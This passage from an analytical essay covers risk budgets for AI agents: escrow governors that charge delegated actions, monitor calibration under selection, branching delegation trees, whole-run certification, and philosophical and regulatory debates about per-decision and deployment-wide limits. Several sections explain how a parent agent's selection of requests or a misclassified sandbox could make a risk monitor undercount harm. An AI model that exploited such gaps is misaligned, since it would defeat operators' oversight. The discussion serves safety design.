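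Suppose the budget is 1%. An agent creates 20 helpers, each of which drafts a repair in its own copy of the code. One asks to read a password, and the governor subtracts 0.2% from the budget. Another asks to deploy its repair, and the governor subtracts 0.3%. A third helper's request would use 0.6%, but only 0.5% remains, so the governor refuses it or asks for a narrower one. The other 17 helpers never leave the sandbox, so they use none of the budget. The budget works like the damage allowance in the left-right example, except that it limits probability instead of damage.

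Let Hᵢ be the event that approved action i causes harm, and let aᵢ be its charge. The governor must set the charge so that

P(Hᵢ | history) ≤ aᵢ,

where the history includes everything that influenced the choice of this request over others. If the charges in every run add up to at most d, then

P(any harm) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ) = Σ E[P(Hᵢ | history)] ≤ E[Σ aᵢ] ≤ d.

The first step is Boole's inequality. The second holds because the overall probability that an action causes harm is the average of its probabilities under the different histories that could precede it. The third replaces each of those probabilities with its charge, which is at least as large, and the last holds because the charges in any run never add up to more than d. The result holds even if the failures are not independent and the number of actions is not known in advance.

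The proof is compatible with the impossibility result because the escrow is not unobtrusive. In the two-room example, the risky action is certain to cause harm once the agent is in the room, so its charge is 100%. That exceeds a budget of 50%, so the governor blocks the action in both rooms, even for an agent that would take it in only one.

Wang also describes a planning method that caps the average charge across runs instead of the charge in each run. A policy that is risky only in the left room has an average charge of 50%, so it would meet the cap. But this method requires a model of how the system behaves on every branch, which the escrow was meant to make unnecessary.

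An agent can search more broadly if only its actions count against its risk budget, rather than every helper it uses. In a simulation with a 5% budget, counting 1% for every helper limited the search to five candidates. When only the chosen candidate counted, the best number of candidates was 14, and the average score rose from 0.697 to 0.737. The simulation assumes that the chosen candidate's risk is at most 1%, however many others the agent had to choose from. That may not be true in practice, because the way an agent chooses among its helpers can change the risk.

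### When selection spoils an average

Suppose half of the helpers' requests are harmless and the other half have a 2% risk. A monitor that rates every request at 1% is right on average, or calibrated. But the parent agent may pass on only the difficult cases, which may be the risky half. Each approved action then has a 2% risk but counts as only 1% towards the run's limit. A 5% limit would allow five of these actions, with a total risk of 9.6% if the failures are independent and up to 10% if they aren't.

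The error can be much larger when the risk is more concentrated. If 1% of the requests carry all the risk and the parent agent selects exactly those, an action rated at 0.1% has a true risk of 10%. This factor of 100 is also the limit for a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of actions. As Wang points out, each level of agents can filter the requests again, so the error may grow from one level to the next.

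A charge that is valid for the full history solves this by definition, because the history includes the reasons for the selection. But such a charge is hard to find, because an exact history will probably never occur again, so no test can measure the risk that follows it.

However, the proof still works if the charges for the actions the governor approves are, on average, at least as high as the harm those actions cause. An operator can check this by recording charges and harms while using the same agents and selection rules as in deployment. If the charges average 0.1%, about 3,000 approved actions without harm would be reasonable evidence that they are high enough. The operator would need to check again after changing the parent agent, even if the monitor and the helpers stayed the same.

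The escrow also depends on which actions its designers class as sandboxed. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, an escrow would have counted no risk from the agents' messages to one another if the designers had classed those messages as sandboxed.

### When agents authorise other agents

An agent with permission to act may pass that permission to its helpers, which may pass it on again. Wang models this as a branching process, in which each authorised agent causes harm with probability p and authorises a random number of others. The average of that number is the reproduction rate, m. The model assumes that all agents act independently and with the same probabilities.

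Let x be the probability of harm anywhere in the resulting tree. The tree is free of harm only if the first agent causes none and the smaller tree below each agent it authorises is also free of harm. If the number of newly authorised agents follows a Poisson distribution, this gives

1 − x = (1 − p)e^(−mx).

The table solves this equation for two values of p.

| Reproduction rate | Average number of authorised agents | Total risk if p is 1 in 10,000 | Total risk if p is 1 in 100,000 |
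|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1.4% | 0.45% |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 58% | 58% |

At a rate of 0.9, the total risk is about ten times the risk of one agent, because there are ten agents on average. At a rate of 1, the total risk is roughly the square root of 2p, where p is the risk of one agent, so making each agent ten times safer reduces the total only about threefold. At a rate of 1.5, making the agents safer hardly helps, because the tree has a 58% chance of growing forever, and in an infinite tree some agent will eventually cause harm.

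No real system creates infinitely many agents, so the 58% is not a forecast. With a reproduction rate of 1.5 and a p of one in 10,000, the total risk is 1.7% if the tree stops ten generations after the first agent and 39% if it stops after 20. Limiting depth can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but a developer who tests only shallow trees may badly underestimate the risk of deeper ones.

Only helpers that receive authority count towards the reproduction rate. If each authorised agent creates three helpers, the rate stays below 1 as long as fewer than a third of them receive authority on average. An escrow can enforce the run's limit at any reproduction rate, provided that agents can divide the remaining budget but not copy it. For example, an agent with 1% left could give 0.4% to each of two helpers and keep 0.2% for itself.

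Wang's results come from calculations and simulations, with no experiments on language-model agents. Wang proposes testing the escrow on coding and banking tasks, and recommends measuring how often agents cause catastrophes and how much useful work they complete.

### Testing whole runs

The alternative is to count how many complete runs fail and ignore individual decisions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for companies that buy an AI controller from a supplier and can't inspect its workings. A run fails if the controller doesn't complete its task or exceeds a damage allowance. The buyer repeats the run many times and calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate. The controller passes if the bound is no higher than a chosen limit, which is 5% in the paper's main tests.

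The amount of testing depends on how close the agent is to the limit. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, a buyer needs 45 runs without a failure. If one run fails, she needs 77 in total, and if 100 fail, she needs 2,275. (To keep this confidence level, she should fix the number of runs in advance, or use a method that allows for repeated checks, instead of adding runs until the agent passes.)

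GS and colleagues tested 12 agents that controlled simulated robots, with 10,000 runs for each set of conditions. Only two agents passed in normal conditions. One of the failing agents always completed its task but exceeded the damage allowance in 19.5% of runs. Another failed narrowly, with a failure rate of 4.6% and an upper bound of 5.1%. The bound would have been about 4.9% if the researchers had not made it stricter to allow for testing nine sets of conditions at once.

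Testing whole runs can require far fewer trials than testing each decision separately. For a run of 100 decisions with a 1% risk limit, about 300 runs without a failure would support the limit with 95% confidence, regardless of how failures within a run depend on one another. If the limit were divided equally, each decision would have a limit of 0.01%. Certifying 100 different decision points separately would then take 30,000 trials without a failure for each, or 3 million in total.

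However, the certificate covers only the policy and conditions that the buyer tested. One of the two successful agents failed in 2.9% of runs under normal conditions, but in 38.9% when the researchers added slight random error to its sensor readings. A new version of the agent would also need its own test. A shield or an escrow can stay in place when the agent changes, as long as the shield's model or the escrow's charges are still valid.

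The test runs must also be independent of one another. GS and colleagues ensured this by resetting the simulator with fresh random conditions each time, but runs in real use may share a cause of failure, such as a faulty update.

A developer can also train the agent with the limit on whole runs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give a method that limits the probability of any unsafe state during a run. They prove that, with high probability, the agent exceeds this limit during training by at most a margin that depends on the bias of their estimates and the number of test runs.

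That margin can require a lot of testing. Mestres and colleagues' formula requires about 120,000 runs at every update just to keep the sampling error in the estimated failure probability below one percentage point with 99% confidence. The formula also has a second requirement that grows with the number of parameters in the policy. They used the method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that some of the proof's assumptions didn't hold in those experiments. A developer who trained an agent this way would still have good reason to test it separately.

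### What each method has to assume

The two-room example shows how differently the methods treat the same agents. The limit is again 50%.

| Method | Agent that is risky in the left room only | Agent that is risky in both rooms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic shield | Allows it | Allows it, breaking the limit | The model of the environment is correct |
| Pessimistic shield | Blocks the risky action | Blocks both risky actions | The model of the environment is correct |
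| Saturated shield | Depends on how the designer divided the risk | Keeps the total within the limit | The model of the environment is correct |
| Risk escrow | Blocks the risky action | Blocks both risky actions | The charges remain valid after selection, and the sandbox holds |
| Whole-run test | Passes it if the limit is slightly above 50% | Rejects it | The policy and conditions are the same in use as in the test |

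The whole-run test can accept one agent and reject the other because it samples both rooms before deployment, but it can't intervene if the agent later behaves differently. An operator could use an escrow to control individual actions and test complete runs with the escrow in place. If more runs ended in harm than the budget allowed, she would know that either some of the charges were too low or the sandbox had failed.

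Each method limits the risk of a single run, so risk still accumulates over many runs. If the risk of any harm over 10,000 runs must stay below 1% and is divided equally among them, each run can have a risk of only one in a million. A whole-run test would then need about 3 million runs without a failure, and an escrow would have to divide a risk budget of one in a million among all the irreversible actions in a run.

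## Should acceptable risk be set for each decision or for the whole deployment?

An operator can divide up a risk budget only after someone has decided how large it should be, and whether it should apply to each decision or to everything the system does. The philosopher Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that the answer depends on whom the system acts for. She calls this the moral proxy problem, and her argument has five steps:

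1. Present-day artificial agents can't bear moral responsibility, so they act as proxies for people who can.
2. An agent may be a proxy for someone at a low level, such as its user or the person who would otherwise have made the decision. Or it may be a proxy for someone at a high level, such as a designer or regulator, who controls many artificial agents at once.
3. Designers should frame each decision as that person would face it. A driver faces one emergency, while a car designer settles how thousands of cars will behave in thousands of emergencies.
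4. People who face a single choice are often risk averse, and this need not be irrational or immoral.
5. Over thousands of independent choices, the same caution almost certainly leads to a worse total, which makes it unreasonable.

An agent should therefore sometimes be cautious if it represents its user, but not if it represents its designer.

### One rescue or a thousand

Money is a poor example of step 4, because someone who takes £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300 may find the first £100 more useful than the next £200. Thoma is interested in the caution that remains when every unit is equally valuable, which she calls pure risk aversion.

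Thoma's main example is a rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At the first accident, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people, and otherwise saves nobody. The second has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first and wouldn't be wrong. For anyone unconvinced, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%, which makes the expected value 1.02 lives, only slightly more than the one life the team could save for certain.

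She offers this as an intuition, not as a survey result. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews experiments in which most people avoid risk. In one set of studies, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the conditions. But those choices were about money, so we can't infer from them how people would choose between rescues.

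Now suppose that a designer has to make the same choice for many rescues at once, and that their outcomes are independent.

| Rescues | Saved by the safe choice | Average saved by the gamble | Standard deviation | Chance that the gamble saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 4.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | ≈0% |

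Over 1,000 rescues, the gamble saves about 1,500 people, give or take 47. A designer who always chose the safe option would save about 500 fewer people to avoid an outcome that practically never happens.

Thoma's other example is a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. She thinks a driver could reasonably stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such emergencies, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200, with a 0.7% chance of more than 250.

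These examples don't show that a deployment needs a limit on its total harm. Thoma's high-level view rules out extra caution in individual decisions, but it still allows us to assess decisions one at a time, because lives saved add up across decisions.

The argument also needs enough cases. If the chance of saving three people is 34%, then over 100 rescues the gamble has a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe choice. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 27,000 rescues. A designer who controls a few hundred decisions can't count on the gamble saving more people overall.

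Independence matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the centre has misjudged the second kind of accident, in which case the team will save three people only 20% of the time. The gamble still has an expected value of 1.41 lives per rescue. But over 1,000 rescues, it has a 10% chance of saving only about 600 people, compared with 1,000 for the safe choice. The mistake would affect every rescue, so adding more rescues can't reduce this 10%. Thoma stipulates independence, so this isn't an error in her argument, but it limits how far we can apply it to thousands of agents that run the same model.

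### The cost of either answer

Thoma doesn't think either level is obviously right. If agents represent their users, more people will almost certainly die in cases like the lane change. If they represent designers, a car may make a choice that its owner would have rejected, and the owner has to live with the memory. Companies and governments would also gain control over decisions that individuals used to make.

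One argument for setting acceptable risk for each decision is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so a company shouldn't impose its own attitude on everyone. An argument for setting it for the whole deployment is that designers settle thousands of cases at once, and the total risk is a known consequence of their work that they shouldn't ignore. Luck also affects who seems responsible. Two owners may use identical cars in the same way, and only one of the cars may ever be in an emergency, so it seems unfair to hold that owner alone responsible.

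Thoma argues that saying users and designers share responsibility doesn't settle how to program the agent, because the two sides would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one case or many. In her talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, she also points out that it begs the question to call a standard setting paternalistic, since that assumes the choice belonged to the user.

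A reader of a short version of Thoma's argument raised a different problem. If an individual could reasonably choose either accident, the designer can't decide by asking what an individual would do. In response, the chapter suggests that users could set their own level of caution, or that the designer could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

Clatterbuck and colleagues say the answer depends on the product. An agent that represents its user, such as an assistant that sends emails in the user's name, should copy the user's attitude to risk. If an agent is more like a tool, its developer could offer a few versions with different levels of risk, as investment firms do with their funds. Between these extremes, an agent could follow its user's preferences within limits that the developer sets.

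This works well when users bear the risk themselves, but in Thoma's cases other people bear it. The driver's feelings about risk seem a weak reason to accept 100 extra deaths among pedestrians and other drivers. I think this favours the high-level view for harms to third parties, provided the designer has allowed for shared errors.

### Samuelson's bet

The rescue problem is an old puzzle in economics, with lives in place of money. Compared with the safe choice, the gamble saves either two more people or one fewer, with equal probability. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such bets.

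The 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000. Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that they have only a one in 2,300 chance of losing money (the 0.04% in the table above). Samuelson nevertheless argued that his colleague was making a mistake, at least if he wanted to maximise expected utility. Maximising expected utility means giving each outcome a number for how good it is, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total.

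The clearest version of the argument works backwards:

1. After 99 bets, the colleague will have somewhere between $9,900 less and $19,800 more than he started with.
2. Suppose he would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth in this range. Then, however the first 99 turn out, he would rather not take the last one, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100.
3. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, then the 98th, and so on back to the first. He should therefore prefer no bets to 100.

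The theorem depends on the condition in step 2. Samuelson warned in a footnote that it doesn't apply if the colleague would accept a single bet once he was richer, and that a long sequence might then be worth taking.

The condition is more demanding than it looks. A person with an exponential utility function has the same attitude to a bet at every level of wealth. If they refused Samuelson's bet, they would also have to refuse to risk $145 on a coin toss, however large the prize. With a logarithmic function, anyone with more than $200 would accept the single bet.

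Economists still disagree about what happens when the condition fails. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, replies that this needs a limit on how bad losses can be, which many standard utility functions lack. In one of his examples, a person must have at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Losing all eleven would cost her $1,100, so here the extra bets are unattractive mainly because they could ruin her.

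Stefánsson questions step 2 of the argument, which assumes that someone who would decline the last bet whatever the result of the first 99 should also decline it before knowing that result. In his example, a risk-averse person might reasonably break this rule. One of 100 tickets will be drawn. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. If she knew that the winning ticket was among the first 34, she might choose B for the certain $2,400. If it was any other ticket, both options would pay nothing. Yet before the draw she might prefer A, because a 33% chance of $3,500 seems better than a 34% chance of $2,400.

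Anyone who accepts this combination of preferences has no reason to accept Samuelson's proof. But, as Stefánsson acknowledges, theories that allow these preferences may recommend refusing a bet on its own and accepting it as one of many. Anyone who uses such a theory therefore needs some other way to decide whether to consider the bet alone or with the others, which is the problem Thoma started with.

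Samuelson's distinction between adding risks and subdividing them applies to AI deployments whichever side is right. He thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have kept the largest possible loss at $100. An insurer that covers twice as many ships makes its average result more predictable but also doubles the most it could lose. A company that grows from a million queries a day to a billion is adding risks in the same way.

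A high chance of coming out ahead is also not enough to justify a gamble. Suppose a new system has a 99.9% chance of saving 100 more lives than the old one and a 0.1% chance of losing a million more. It would almost certainly do better, but on average about 900 more people would die. Thoma's examples avoid this problem because the gamble also has the better average outcome.

### Each person's prospects or the outcome for everyone

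Another approach is to judge the risk by whether we can justify it to each person who bears it, rather than by how the person in control should regard it. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends a version of this view based on people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed.

Frick's main example involves a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die of the virus. Frick argues that it can still be the right choice, because each child has good reason to prefer a 0.1% risk of death to a certain limp. On his view, we shouldn't reject it merely because the total number of deaths is large.

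Critics say that this puts too much weight on not knowing who will be harmed. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013) that if a decision-maker can already tell what she would choose if she knew the outcome, she should choose it now. With a million children, she can be practically certain that some will die under the second vaccine. If she would refuse to let them die to spare the others a limp once she knew who they were, she should also refuse before she knows.

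Both sides have a point, but the prospects view has a particular weakness for AI systems. A third vaccine might have a 0.1% chance of failing for all million children at once. Each child's prospects would be the same as under the second vaccine, so a rule based only on individual prospects would make the two equivalent, but a government would have good reason to treat them differently.

Looking at individual prospects shows when risk is concentrated on particular people, which totals hide. If the second vaccine always failed for 1,000 children with a known gene, the expected number of deaths would still be 1,000, but those children would be certain to die. Similarly, a chatbot with a low average failure rate might fail nearly every time for speakers of one language.

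A per-query limit doesn't cap each person's risk either. At a risk of one in a million per query, someone who sends 20 queries a year has a 0.002% chance of getting a harmful answer that year, and someone who sends 2,000 has a 0.2% chance. People who never use the system may also be at risk, for example if it helps someone attack them. A limit meant to protect individuals would have to cap each person's total risk over a stated period.

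### Flight hours and demands

Engineers have long had to choose a unit for measuring risk. For large aircraft, American and European regulators require any failure that would normally destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, they interpret this as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each such type of failure.

The limit is based on the safety record of earlier aircraft. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators treated that rate as a total risk budget and divided it among the roughly 100 types of catastrophic failure they assumed an aircraft might have.

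It is still a rate, however. If each of the 100 types of failure occurred at the limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have one catastrophic failure a year on average, and one that flew 100 million hours would have ten. The unit also affects what counts as equally safe. If a failure can happen only on landing, an aircraft on ten-hour flights could have ten times the risk per landing of one on one-hour flights, but the same average risk per hour.

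IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets risk limits in two units. If a system has to act no more than once a year, like many emergency shutdown systems, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. If the system acts more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Each of the standard's four safety integrity levels has a limit in each unit.

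| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands and is needed once a year will fail about once in 1,000 years. The same system would fail nearly nine times a year if it were needed every hour. The hourly limit for the same level allows about one failure in 1,100 years.

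The same reasoning suggests that a limit per query is adequate only for a system that is rarely used. A mechanism that shuts down a misbehaving agent might act once a year, so we can judge its risk mostly from its failure rate per use. A filter that screens a million harmful requests a day is closer to a system in continuous use, so a limit over time would suit it better.

### What AI frameworks leave open

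Abbas and colleagues set their limit per request and Duffey sets his per run, but the main company frameworks from 2025 mostly base their thresholds on capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) set levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Neither gives a maximum probability of catastrophe per output, per year or per deployment.

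OpenAI's framework defines the size of harm it covers as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a total, not an amount per query. But a limit on risk also needs a probability and a period, and the framework leaves those to judgement.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closer. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, and to set criteria in advance for deciding whether it is acceptable. They may base those criteria on capabilities. The code doesn't set a common numerical limit or a unit. The EU's AI Act, which the code supports, defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by harm that can spread at scale. The extent of use is therefore relevant under European law, but the law doesn't specify how much harm from that use is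 acceptable.

Caution about numbers is reasonable here, because nobody can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a false figure could give more confidence than an honest description. But stating an acceptable risk without saying what it covers and over what period can hide large differences. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe for each model it releases. If it releases four models a year and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 33%. If ten companies each accept a 1% chance per year, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is up to 10%.

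### When the safer system is the more popular one

A cap on the risk of each query lets total harm rise with traffic, and it also depends on what counts as a query. Suppose the cap is one in 50,000 and an agent does a job in one step with a risk of one in 10,000, which breaks the cap. If its developer divides the job into ten steps with a risk of one in 100,000 each, every step meets the cap, but the job is as dangerous as before. A limit per completed job would treat the two versions alike.

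A cap on the whole deployment has the opposite fault, because it can penalise a system for being useful. Suppose human advisers give seriously harmful advice in one of every 10,000 consultations, while an AI system does so in one of every 100,000. If people need 100 million consultations a year, human advisers would cause 10,000 harms and the AI system 1,000.

Now suppose a regulator allows the AI system at most 100 harms a year. The system can then handle only 10 million consultations, and human advisers have to handle the other 90 million, causing 9,000 harms. The total is 9,100 harms, compared with 1,000 if the AI system had handled every consultation, so the cap reduces the harm from AI but increases the total harm to the public.

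Such a cap is also easy to avoid. If the regulator applied it to each product, ten companies could offer the same system and together cause 1,000 harms without any of them breaking the limit.

A comparison with the human failure rate avoids both problems, but only for use that replaces human work. Let a be the AI system's risk per consultation, h the human risk, n the number of AI consultations and r the number that replace human ones. The change in total harm is

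an − hr.

In the example, a is a tenth of h, so total harm falls if more than a tenth of the AI consultations replace human ones. If only 5 million of the 100 million replace human consultations, the AI system causes 1,000 harms and prevents 500. Deploying it could still be worthwhile, because 95 million people get advice they wouldn't otherwise have had. But the justification would then be the value of that advice, not that the system is safer than a person.

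The human baseline can mislead in other ways. It may include the worst advisers as well as the competent ones, and it changes as advisers start using AI in their work. Most importantly, human advisers make many of their mistakes independently. If one faulty update made an AI system give the same harmful advice to a million people in a day, its average failure rate over ten years could still be lower than theirs.

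For harms that are limited and roughly additive, a regulator would do better to set a maximum rate per completed task, compare it with the realistic alternative and review it as use grows. A fixed cap on total risk makes more sense for catastrophes, because many small benefits may not make up for one catastrophe. The cap would have to cover a stated period and every company whose systems could cause the catastrophe, and someone would have to divide the allowance among those companies.
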